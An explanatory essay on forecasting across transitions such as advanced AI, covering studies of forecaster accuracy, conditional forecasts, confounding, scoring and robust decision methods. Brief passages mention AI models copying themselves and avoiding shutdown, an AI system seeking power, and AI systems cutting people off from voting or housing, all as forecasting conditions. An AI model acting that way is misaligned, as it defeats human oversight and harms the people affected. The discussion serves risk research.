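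Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing, which they thought unsurprising in a field where hardly anyone learns whether a guess was right. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, though, so they could show that the experts disagreed widely but not who was wrong. They also tested the joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. It didn't hold up, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

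In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individuals did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individuals' forecasts, but it still did not beat predicting that the trend would continue.

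Both groups were much too cautious about AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated results on three standard tests of language models. Across all four outcomes, the experts' average forecast was about 25% and the superforecasters' about 10%. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these give Brier scores of about 0.58 and 0.82, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% each time would have scored 0.25. The four misses shouldn't be counted as separate mistakes, because one misjudgement about how fast language models would improve could have produced them all.

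In a 2026 report, "What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...", the institute said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert in its newer surveys is also substantially underestimating progress.

The same participants were too hopeful about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

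Forecasts have also overestimated the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might overtake people. Early in 2026 the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable ones was very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, though most of the others were on schedule. They had a motive to grade themselves generously, but still reported falling behind. If that pace continued, something the scenario placed three years ahead would take about 4.6 years.

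Technology forecasts have erred in both directions, so forecasters can't correct them by shifting every date the same way. Somebody who saw how badly people had underestimated language models, and responded by bringing every technology forecast forward, would have made the carbon and hydrogen forecasts even worse. The sensible response is to widen the range of dates. A date for AI that might be off by a factor of one and a half either way is good enough for choosing between plans that suit a transition in two years and plans that suit one in twenty, but not for a choice that depends on whether the transition comes in 2028 or 2030.

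### Whom to trust about the long run

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy didn't show whose long-run forecasts deserve belief, as the organisers had hoped it would. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

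A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a real connection, because most of the participants were good forecasters with similar scores, and luck on 38 questions could easily hide it. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Until then, this track record is almost no help in choosing between a calm forecaster and a worried one.

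### The revolutions of 1989

None of these studies collected forecasts of a transition that then occurred. The closest well-documented case is the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe. In June 1989 the Solidarity movement won nearly all the seats it was allowed to contest in Poland's election. By the end of the year the Berlin Wall was open, Romania's dictator was dead, and communist parties across the region had lost or given up their monopoly on power.

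Few people, even in East Germany, expected the revolution there in 1989. The economist Timur Kuran, in "Now Out of Never" (1991), cites a survey that asked East Germans, four months after the Wall opened, whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Kuran's explanation is that people living under a repressive government hide what they think. Václav Havel, the Czech dissident, had described a greengrocer who puts a party slogan in his shop window to avoid trouble. His neighbours see the slogan and conclude that the regime has support, or at least that they would be alone in opposing it, so they put up slogans too.

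In Kuran's model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before she joins. It falls if she comes to hate the regime more, or to fear it less. Suppose ten people have these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The first person protests alone. The next two would each join only if they saw two protesters, so nobody follows. Suppose one of them then has a bad day at a government office, and her threshold drops from two protesters to one. She joins the first protester. The third person now sees two protesters and joins, which brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street.

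In another town the thresholds are 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The only difference is that the third person needs to see three protesters instead of two. If the second person's threshold drops to 1 in this town, she joins and the protest stops at two people.

Before the bad day, an observer would have seen one protester in each town. To tell the towns apart, he would have needed to know everyone's threshold. A survey wouldn't reveal the thresholds, because people who hide their opinions from the police will also hide them from a pollster, and they may not know their own thresholds until the moment comes. The secret police can't reliably collect the information either. So even those with the most to lose couldn't predict the date, and counting protesters would have given little warning. Afterwards the revolution looked inevitable, partly because people who had kept quiet for years could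 now say, truthfully or not, that they had always opposed the regime.

Observers could not have foreseen the date of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, but they could have foreseen a good deal else. Soviet tanks had crushed risings in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe and that every nation should be free to choose its own system. Observers could infer that protest had become less dangerous. They could also have predicted from Kuran's mechanism that a revolution, if it started, would be fast, and that success in one country would lower the threshold for protest in neighbouring countries.

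A forecaster in 1980 might reasonably have given these governments a 4% chance of falling in any one year, which comes to 64% over 25 years. She would have been fairly confident that they would fall within that period but unable to predict the year. Her 25-year forecast would have been enough for a bank deciding whether to make a thirty-year loan to East Germany.

Tetlock's 1988 group made their nuclear forecasts a year before the Soviet bloc began to collapse, so they are a rare example of people unknowingly forecasting across a transition. They were asked about Pakistan and North Korea, and those questions still made sense after the Soviet Union fell apart. They were not asked about Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which became independent in 1991 with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory and which Tetlock added in 1997. The forecasts therefore missed two of the most urgent proliferation questions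 of the early 1990s, because nobody had thought to ask them. The group had only 13 forecasters, too few to show much about accuracy across the transition, and the main results pool them with the 1997 group.

### Whether anyone acted on the forecasts

In 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether forecasts change anyone's decisions. One forecaster argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting, and estimated that they had put nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years of work into it. This critic had been ranked first on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and had made a five-figure sum on another prediction site.

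The critic argued that, after so much money had been spent on forecasting, there should be important decisions that had clearly gone better because of it, but knew of hardly any. The critic contrasted this with results from other causes, such as about 200,000 lives saved by bednets and other malaria prevention, or hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. The critic also likened forecasting to cryptocurrency, a tool whose admirers go looking for problems it might solve, and suggested that people carry on because forecasting is a game that feels like work.

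The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied, declaring his conflict of interest. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards and had advised senior American security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. He also pointed to citations in major reports on AI. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and providers of public data, whose benefits are equally diffuse, rather than with bednets. He conceded that the field's influence was far from what he had hoped, and that the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI had underwhelmed him.

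His best public example is a large funder that invited proposals for better AI benchmarks after the 2022 tournament. Participants had predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and progress on those benchmarks turned out to have little bearing on their disagreements about AI's effects. The funder cited the tournament in its announcement and told the institute that the tournament had played a role. The same forecasters had underestimated the speed of AI progress, but the funder only needed to know that existing tests would become too easy soon enough to make new ones worth paying for, and could do without the exact date.

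One example, reported by the organisation that benefits from it, doesn't justify $100 million. The confidential cases may be much better, and funders who have seen them can reasonably take them into account, but outsiders can't. Even taken at face value, the cases mostly show that important people listened, not that they made different or better decisions. One commenter thought the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was absurd. If so, advice based on it might have made the companies' policies worse.

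The critic's evidence is also thin, because it consists only of not having seen results. It is harder to tell whether a forecast slightly improved a regulation than to count hens in a barn. Another commenter, who works on a site that collects predictions about social-science experiments, could name organisations interested in forecasts that together spend more than $100 billion a year. If forecasts made that spending just 0.1% more effective, they would repay the whole $100 million in one year. The critic distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny percentage by a huge number, and is right to distrust this one because nobody has measured the percentage. The same commenter expected most of the interested organisations to do nothing substantial with the forecasts they received.

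The critic's argument is stronger against paying for more forecasting platforms and contests, which produce forecasts that nobody is waiting to use, than against a forecast that an official needs for a specific decision, such as the warning at Pinatubo.

A randomised trial could replace much of this argument with evidence. A grant-maker could obtain forecasts for half of its applications, chosen at random, and later compare how the two sets of grants turned out. The commenter with the prediction site knew of no completed trial like this and was working on one. That trial will be most informative about grants that succeed or fail within a few years. For decisions whose results arrive only after a transition, it would end too late to help anyone decide whether to keep paying the forecasters.

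## Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a probability for one event on the assumption that another event happens. Forecasters write P(B|A) for the probability of B given A, and define it as

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If there is a 40% chance of snow tomorrow and a 30% chance that it both snows and your train doesn't run, the chance that the train doesn't run given snow is 0.30/0.40, or 75%.

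Near a transition, a forecaster can sometimes split a question she can't answer into two and answer one of them. For example, she may feel unable to say whether American unemployment will be above 10% in 2040 because she doesn't know whether general AI will have arrived by then. If it hasn't arrived, the usual regularities probably still hold, and past recessions might justify a probability of about 5%. If it has arrived, she may only be willing to say that the probability is between 10% and 90%. If she gives AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, her overall probability is at least 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 6.5% and at most 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 30.5%. That range is wide, but good enough for some decisions. If she gives AI an 80% chance of arriving, the range runs from 9% to 73%. She knows equally little about the world after the transition in both cases, but her ignorance widens the range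 less when the transition is less likely.

Forecasters can also treat events before the transition as evidence about what comes after it. Suppose a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. A feared outcome has a 30% chance of happening if the sign appears and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so its overall probability is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. A forecaster who answers 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she first learns whether the sign has appeared, she answers 30% or 5%, and her expected score falls to 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.08.

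The improvement of 0.01 is the average squared distance between her new forecast and her old one (0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05²). An indicator is therefore worth watching if it has a reasonable chance of appearing and would change her forecast a lot. By this measure, a sign with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing is worth almost nothing, however alarming it would be.

People can use the same arithmetic to find inconsistencies in their forecasts. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, imagines an expert who gives an outcome a 10% chance, then considers a related event and finds that her answers imply 13%. For instance, the expert might give the event a 40% chance, and the outcome a 25% chance if the event happens and 5% if it doesn't. Molly thinks this exercise is most useful for new technologies, where experts disagree about what causes what as well as about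 the probabilities, so averaging their forecasts helps less.

### Growing a tree of questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's systematic search, from May 2022 to October 2023, for good indicators of the danger from AI. The distant outcome was human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

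The researchers first interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then listed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise this probability a lot. They chose the best event, made it more specific, and said what their probability of extinction would be if it happened. Then they did the same for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. This produced a tree in which each branch is an event that happens or doesn't, and each path ends in a new probability of extinction. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

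Most of the interviewees' ideas were too vague to score, so a team of writers turned them into 75 precise questions. One expert worried that AI systems would deprive many people of control over their own lives, for example by blacklisting them. The writers turned this worry into a question whose answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in at least one country do any of five things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

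Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute forecasting each question, and the researchers used these forecasts and other quick ratings to choose a shortlist. In the main survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts also took part, but they had less time and each answered only three or six questions.

To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used a measure from information theory. A person who gives an outcome probability p has an uncertainty of

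H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The score of a question is the share of this uncertainty that its answer would remove on average. If U is extinction and c is the event in the question, the score is

1 − [P(c) · H(P(U|c)) + P(not c) · H(P(U|not c))] / H(P(U))

A question scores 0% if it is irrelevant and 100% if its answer settles the matter. The indicator that lowered the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08 would score about 14%. The institute calls its measure "value of information", but it counts changes in belief even if they wouldn't improve anyone's decision.

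The table gives the average scores of some of the questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2030, revenue from deep learning has been doubling every two years | 1.7% | 0.6% |
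| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts think small groups could soon make a pathogen able to cause extinction | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, making it safe looks very hard, and politicians pay little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned with its makers' aims | 0.4% | 14.7% |
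| By 2040, machines match human intelligence (a popular question on Metaculus) | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The researchers also asked the superforecasters to rate ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the institute's 13 rated questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers by 2030, the institute's were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates, the advantage was larger but could have been due to chance.

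The institute's advantage in this comparison is unsurprising, because people on forecasting sites choose questions they find interesting, and few of them are trying to predict extinction. Popular questions about chess and AI-made films scored 0.00%. The size of the advantage depends on very few people. The score of 3.6% for the second event in the table comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person, half of the risk of extinction (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005) comes from this scenario. The question scored 25% for that person and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. McCaslin and colleagues reasonably kept the outlier, because one person in such a small sample may represent a real faction, but this leaves the ranking very uncertain.

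The shortlist was also unreliable. As a check, the researchers had added a question chosen at random from the bottom half of the early ratings, and the experts rated it second among the questions that would have answers by 2030.

The experts found questions about 2040 to 2070 far more informative than questions about 2030, with average scores of 5.9% and 0.63%. The superforecasters saw little difference. If the experts are right, most of the best indicators will become available too late to help anyone plan for a transition, unless the transition is a long way off.

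The forecasters' opinions also changed for reasons outside the trees. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters raised their overall probability of extinction about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Only two of the questions had produced an average change that large. The two forecasters may have learned something from the news or from thinking through combinations of events, but people whose estimates can quadruple in a few months probably can't predict precisely how they would react to an event in 2030.

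### Two groups and a question that might settle things

People who disagree about what follows a transition can use conditional forecasts to look for an earlier event that would bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

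*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents its project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration, because the worried and sceptical groups remained far apart. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of the participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would narrow the gap, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of it.

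Arithmetic explains part of this result. Suppose a sceptic's forecast is 0.12% and would rise to 20% if some event happened. She can give that event a probability of at most 0.0012/0.20 = 0.6%, since otherwise her overall forecast would already be above 0.12%. So only an event she considers very unlikely could raise her forecast that much. The worried group could still lower their forecasts if the dangers they expected failed to appear.

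Conditioning helped locate the disagreement. Both the sceptics and the worried group thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. Assuming a catastrophe requires such AI, their median forecasts imply that the chance of catastrophe if it arrives is roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. They agree that the transition will probably come but disagree about what happens next, especially how fast. The worried group's median year for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance that AI severely harms humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%.

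One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics had mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would take a demonstration seriously. The worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the worried group relied on long arguments because they were predicting a break with the past, while the sceptics could simply point to the historical record. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, no matter who makes them.

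Test results like METR's make good conditions because people can observe them soon. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025) takes this approach. It breaks a possible harm into steps and has experts estimate how each step would change at different levels of AI capability, because the link between capability and harm is too complex to calculate directly.

### The economy at three speeds

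A condition can also be a whole scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes three speeds of AI progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises it, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it completes five-day coding tasks and runs partly autonomous laboratories. Under rapid progress, it surpasses all humans at many tasks and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute and its academic partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. The economists gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

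Given rapid progress, the median economist expected the economy to grow by 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% without any condition, and expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives forecasts that 59.2% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050 under slow progress, 57.0% under moderate and 55.0% under rapid. The average of these, weighted by each scenario's probability, is 57.6%, close to the unconditional forecast of 58%, so the economists' answers are largely consistent.

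The conditional forecasts also show that the economists would learn little from knowing the speed of AI progress. Their median forecasts for the labour force differ by only about four percentage points between slow and rapid progress, but their 80% range under rapid progress alone runs from 45.5% to 61%. Their range for growth under rapid progress runs from 1% to 7% a year. Over 25 years, an economy would grow by 28% at the low end of that range and to more than five times its size at the high end. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that only 5.2% of the variance lies between the scenarios. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will exist.

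This finding suggests that a more accurate date for the transition would settle little of the economic dispute, which is useful to know when deciding what to study. It also shows a limit of conditioning, because the economists can identify the scenario in which most things might change but can predict little about it. A few respondents doubted that the question would still make sense in that scenario, because American GDP might no longer matter or the United States might no longer exist.

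### Assuming the transition comes in a world like today's

Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker, uses a broader condition. He found that many actions meant to make a transition to advanced AI go better would help on one theory of the future and do harm on another. He proposed asking which actions would help if the transition happened in a world otherwise much like today's, for instance because it came soon and developers used methods like the present ones. He calls this "nearcasting", after nowcasting, in which a forecaster estimates who would win an election if people voted today.

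In Karnofsky's main example, an imaginary company has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. It trains its systems by having people approve or disapprove of their behaviour on many kinds of task. It can delay releasing a system by 6 to 24 months to make it safer, without a less careful rival overtaking it. Karnofsky can then ask fairly concrete questions, such as which safety measures the company should try. With a vaguer condition, like "AI arrives some time this century", he would first have to guess what the companies, governments and technology of that time would be like.

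He gives two further reasons for choosing this condition. First, work done in advance is most useful if the transition comes very soon, because the assumption is then more likely to be true and people will have little time to think once events begin. Second, people can repeat the exercise every few years and see which conclusions change. He admits that this is a weak way to learn, since a conclusion can stay the same for years and still be wrong.

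The assumption leaves out changes that happen before the transition. If the world has barely changed when AI is a year from transforming it, the transition must be very abrupt. Karnofsky recognises this and expects the real one to be less sudden. A more gradual transition would give governments time to pass laws and companies time to reorganise, and by the end few of the actors might resemble those in his example. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* compares two paths. If AI first speeds up AI research inside a few companies, general AI may arrive while governments and other institutions have changed little. If AI transforms the wider economy first, it will already be a much bigger political issue by the time general AI arrives. A nearcast is a poor guide to this second path, though a reasonable one to the first.

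A nearcast also doesn't include the probability of its condition, so the plan that looks best in it may not be the best plan. Suppose one plan is worth 100 if the world is still like today's and −20 if it isn't, and another is worth 40 either way. A nearcaster would choose the first plan, but it has the higher expected value only if the condition is more than 50% likely.

### When a good policy looks dangerous

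P(catastrophe | policy) reflects both the policy's effects and whatever else tends to be true when governments adopt such policies, so it can differ from the probability of catastrophe if we adopt the policy.

Say the danger from AI becomes visible half the time. Governments adopt a safety policy in 90% of the cases where they can see the danger and in 10% of the others. The policy always helps. It cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 30% when the danger is visible, and from 10% to 5% when it isn't. A forecaster who knows all this and learns only that a government has adopted the policy should infer that the danger is probably visible. Her two conditional forecasts are

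with the policy: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%

without it: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

Both forecasts are exactly right, but a minister who compared them would reject a policy that makes everyone safer. The visible danger is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the policy and the outcome.

To find the effect of the policy, the forecaster has to keep the danger the same with and without it. If every government adopted the policy, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. If none did, it would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. So the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe by 7.5 percentage points, although the conditional forecasts make it look as if the policy raises it by 14.5.

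Milder confounding is harder to notice. If governments adopted the policy in 60% of visible cases and 40% of others, the conditional forecasts would be 20% with it and 22% without it. The policy would still look useful, but much less useful than it is.

McCaslin and colleagues ran into this problem in their trees, where they hadn't asked whether the links between events were causal. Their experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems had shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030 than if they had not. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this odd. Such an incident might reveal that AI is more dangerous than people had hoped, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. The institute replied that only a handful of experts had answered the question, and that they might not expect this kind of incident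 to provoke much of a response. By contrast, the worried group in the adversarial collaboration would have become less worried about extinction if a series of incidents had killed many people or done great damage. We can't tell from either forecast what would happen if somebody prevented an incident or kept it secret, though keeping it secret would not make the AI systems any safer.

Forecasters can deal with a known confounder by asking separately about the case where the danger is visible and the case where it is hidden. For confounders nobody has listed, they can ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether to adopt the policy, because the result of the toss gives no information about the danger. People may still find it hard to ignore the usual reasons for adopting a policy.

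The results of two recent surveys depend on how well participants separated the effects of an action from the circumstances that would prompt it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the harm from AI over five years, first if organisations and governments carry on as before, then if they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. If an expert assumed that governments would make those efforts only after a disaster, the second estimate would be too high and would understate what the efforts achieve. In the economic survey, respondents forecast the effect of each of six policies "in isolation". The economists expected a retraining programme to raise the share of adults in the labour force by one percentage point in 2030 under rapid progress. "In isolation" rules out the effects of other policies, but an economist's forecast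 could still reflect assumptions about the conditions that led Congress to fund the programme.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true. The economists gave the retraining programme a 10% chance of becoming law, so by their own estimate there is a 90% chance that nobody will learn whether their forecast of its effect was right. Even if the condition comes true, an outcome beyond the transition may be too distant to check, since nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for another 74 years. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. Their superforecasters often gave answers that broke the rules of probability, making extinction together with an earlier event more likely than extinction itself. The researchers suggest asking the participants again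 after 2030 to see whether they have changed their minds as they said they would. That would test how well participants predict their own changes of mind, but not whether their forecasts about extinction are accurate.

Scoring only the forecasts whose conditions are met can reward an adviser for lying. Suppose a government will choose whichever of two programmes its adviser says is more likely to succeed. She believes that the first has a 50% chance and the second 10%. If she says so, the government picks the first, and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she claims that the first has only a 5% chance, the government picks the second, and her expected score improves to 0.09, since lower scores are better. She looks more accurate because the government is running a programme that she is 90% sure will fail, and nobody tests her false forecast for the first.

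One proposed remedy is reciprocal scoring, which splits skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards each group for predicting the other's median answer. Because the scores don't depend on what actually happens, the method works for conditions that never come true and for questions about the distant future. If the groups can't communicate and have much the same evidence, the easiest way to predict the other group's answer is often to work out the right one, so the reward gives forecasters a reason to think hard.

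But the method rewards agreement, and two groups can agree on a mistake. If both assume that the world changes slowly, both may answer 10% when the evidence supports 40%, and still score perfectly. Someone who notices the mistake but expects the other group to miss it loses points by answering 40%. After a transition, when shared assumptions are most likely to fail, the method discourages the people who could correct them. The best answer also depends on which group a forecaster is matched with. A participant in the adversarial collaboration would have done best by answering about 0.12% if the organisers had matched her with the sceptics, and about 20% if with the worried group.

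Forecasts of other people's verdicts are also easy to misreport. The institute asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first published this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. An expert who expects a share of 23% on average could put the probability that at least half the panel will say "rapid" anywhere from 0% to 46%.

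Decision markets produce conditional forecasts from traders who lose money when they are wrong. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the government adopts a policy and a catastrophe happens. If the government doesn't adopt the policy, every trader gets a refund. A second contract works the same way for the case without the policy. The two prices are forecasts of the probability of a catastrophe with and without the policy, and the government chooses the option with the lower price.

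The refunds don't remove confounding. If traders expect the government to act mainly when it sees danger, honest trading would put the prices near 27.5 and 13 cents, and a government that followed them would reject the good policy. The problem shrinks if the government commits to following the prices alone, but few governments would do that, and traders may suspect that even a committed government will make an exception in an emergency.

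The government could solve this with a lottery, following the market in 90% of cases and tossing a coin in the other 10%, with refunds for all trades except those on the coin-toss cases. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the danger, so the prices should settle near 17.5 and 25 cents. This rule would also stop traders from profiting by steering the government towards the option they find easier to predict. But the government would have to choose the worse option in 5% of cases, and traders would have much less reason to do research because 90% of their trades would be refunded. That may be acceptable for a city that tests many small policies, but governments are unlikely to toss a coin over a law that they think human survival depends on.

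Traders in a market also need to be able to collect their winnings. A contract that pays out after human extinction is worthless, so its price would stay near zero whatever traders believed. Even without extinction, traders might have to wait decades for their money, and would have to trust that money, courts and the exchange will survive the transition. They could bet instead on something earlier, such as METR's test results in 2030. Someone would then have to forecast separately how those results relate to the world after the transition, and no trade could test that forecast in time.

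## Choosing without agreed probabilities

After eight weeks of argument in the adversarial collaboration, the worried experts' median forecast was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. A government that had to decide that month could not have waited for them to agree, and an average of about 10% would have represented neither group. But people can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the probabilities, usually by looking for a robust choice. This is an option that does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

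Much of the work on such choices comes from RAND, an American research institute, and deals with what it calls deep uncertainty. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, this exists when experts or the people with a stake in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. which model describes how the main forces in a system affect one another
2. what probabilities to give the key variables
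3. how to weigh the possible outcomes against one another

AI more capable than people raises all three problems. Economists disagree about how to model its effect on growth. The worried and sceptical groups disagreed about probabilities. People who accept the same forecast may still disagree about how to weigh a small risk to everyone's future against better medicine for patients alive today.

RAND contrasts its approach with "predict-then-act", in which analysts settle on a forecast and then choose whatever is best if the forecast is right. It blames this habit for overconfidence among experts and distrust among the public. That is too harsh as a general verdict, since thousands of people survived at Pinatubo because the authorities acted on the scientists' prediction. But the scientists there agreed, and the right response was obvious.

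### A project that is never the best

The research group that had to choose between a quick project and a slow one might have a third option, which is to start the slow project but publish whatever it has halfway through. This staged project is worth 45 if the transition comes early and 85 if it comes late. The 85 is less than the slow project's 100 because publishing twice takes extra time.

An option's regret in a given future is how much less it yields than the best option would have. If the transition comes late, the slow project yields 100 and the quick one yields 60, so the group's regret for choosing the quick one is 40.

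| Project | Pays if early | Pays if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Slow | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Staged | 45 | 85 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A group that wants to minimize its largest regret will choose the staged project, and it needs no probabilities to do so. The staged project is never the best of the three, but it always comes within 15 of the best.

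If the group does have a probability e for an early transition, it can also compare expected values. The quick project is worth 60, the slow one 100 − 100e, and the staged one 85 − 40e. The staged project beats the slow one if e is above 25% and beats the quick one if e is below 62.5%. A very rough forecast is therefore enough to choose the staged project if it places e between those two figures.

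Suppose the group asks three advisers, who put the chance of an early transition at 30%, 45% and 60%. If only the quick and slow projects were available, the advisers would disagree about which to choose, because the slow project is better below 40% and the quick one is better above it. Once the staged project is available, all three recommend it, so the group can choose it without resolving their disagreement about the transition.

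The staged project also makes forecasts less valuable. If early and late are equally likely, the group expects 65 without a forecast, up from 60. A perfect forecast would raise this to 80, so it is worth 15 instead of 20. A forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth 5 instead of 10. People who distrust forecasts of the transition can therefore look for better options as well as better forecasters.

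The group was lucky to have such an option. If the staged project paid only 20 and 60, the quick project would be at least as good in both futures, and the advisers would face their original problem again.

Choosing by regret can also make you switch between two projects because of a third that you don't want, which seems irrational. Suppose there is a fourth project, a gamble that loses 20 if the transition comes early and gains 160 if it comes late. The best possible result in the late future is now 160, so the regrets have to be recalculated. The largest regret is 100 for the quick project, 60 for the slow one, 75 for the staged one and 80 for the gamble. Under the rule, you would turn down the gamble but now choose the slow project instead of the staged one.

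Other rules that avoid probabilities lead to other choices. A group that considers only each project's worst result will choose the quick project, whose result is never below 60. A group that requires a result of at least 40 in every future can choose either the quick or the staged project, but if it requires at least 50, only the quick one qualifies. Somebody has to choose the rule and the standard, because the table doesn't determine either.

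### Running a plan through many futures

The table has only two futures. A real decision may depend on a dozen uncertain quantities, so analysts use a computer to work out how each option performs under many combinations of them. The best-known procedure is Robust Decision Making, or RDM. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper, the RAND analysts behind it, trace it to work in the early 1990s. The problems they were studying included climate change and the conversion of eastern Europe's communist economies to markets after the revolutions that had surprised most East Germans.

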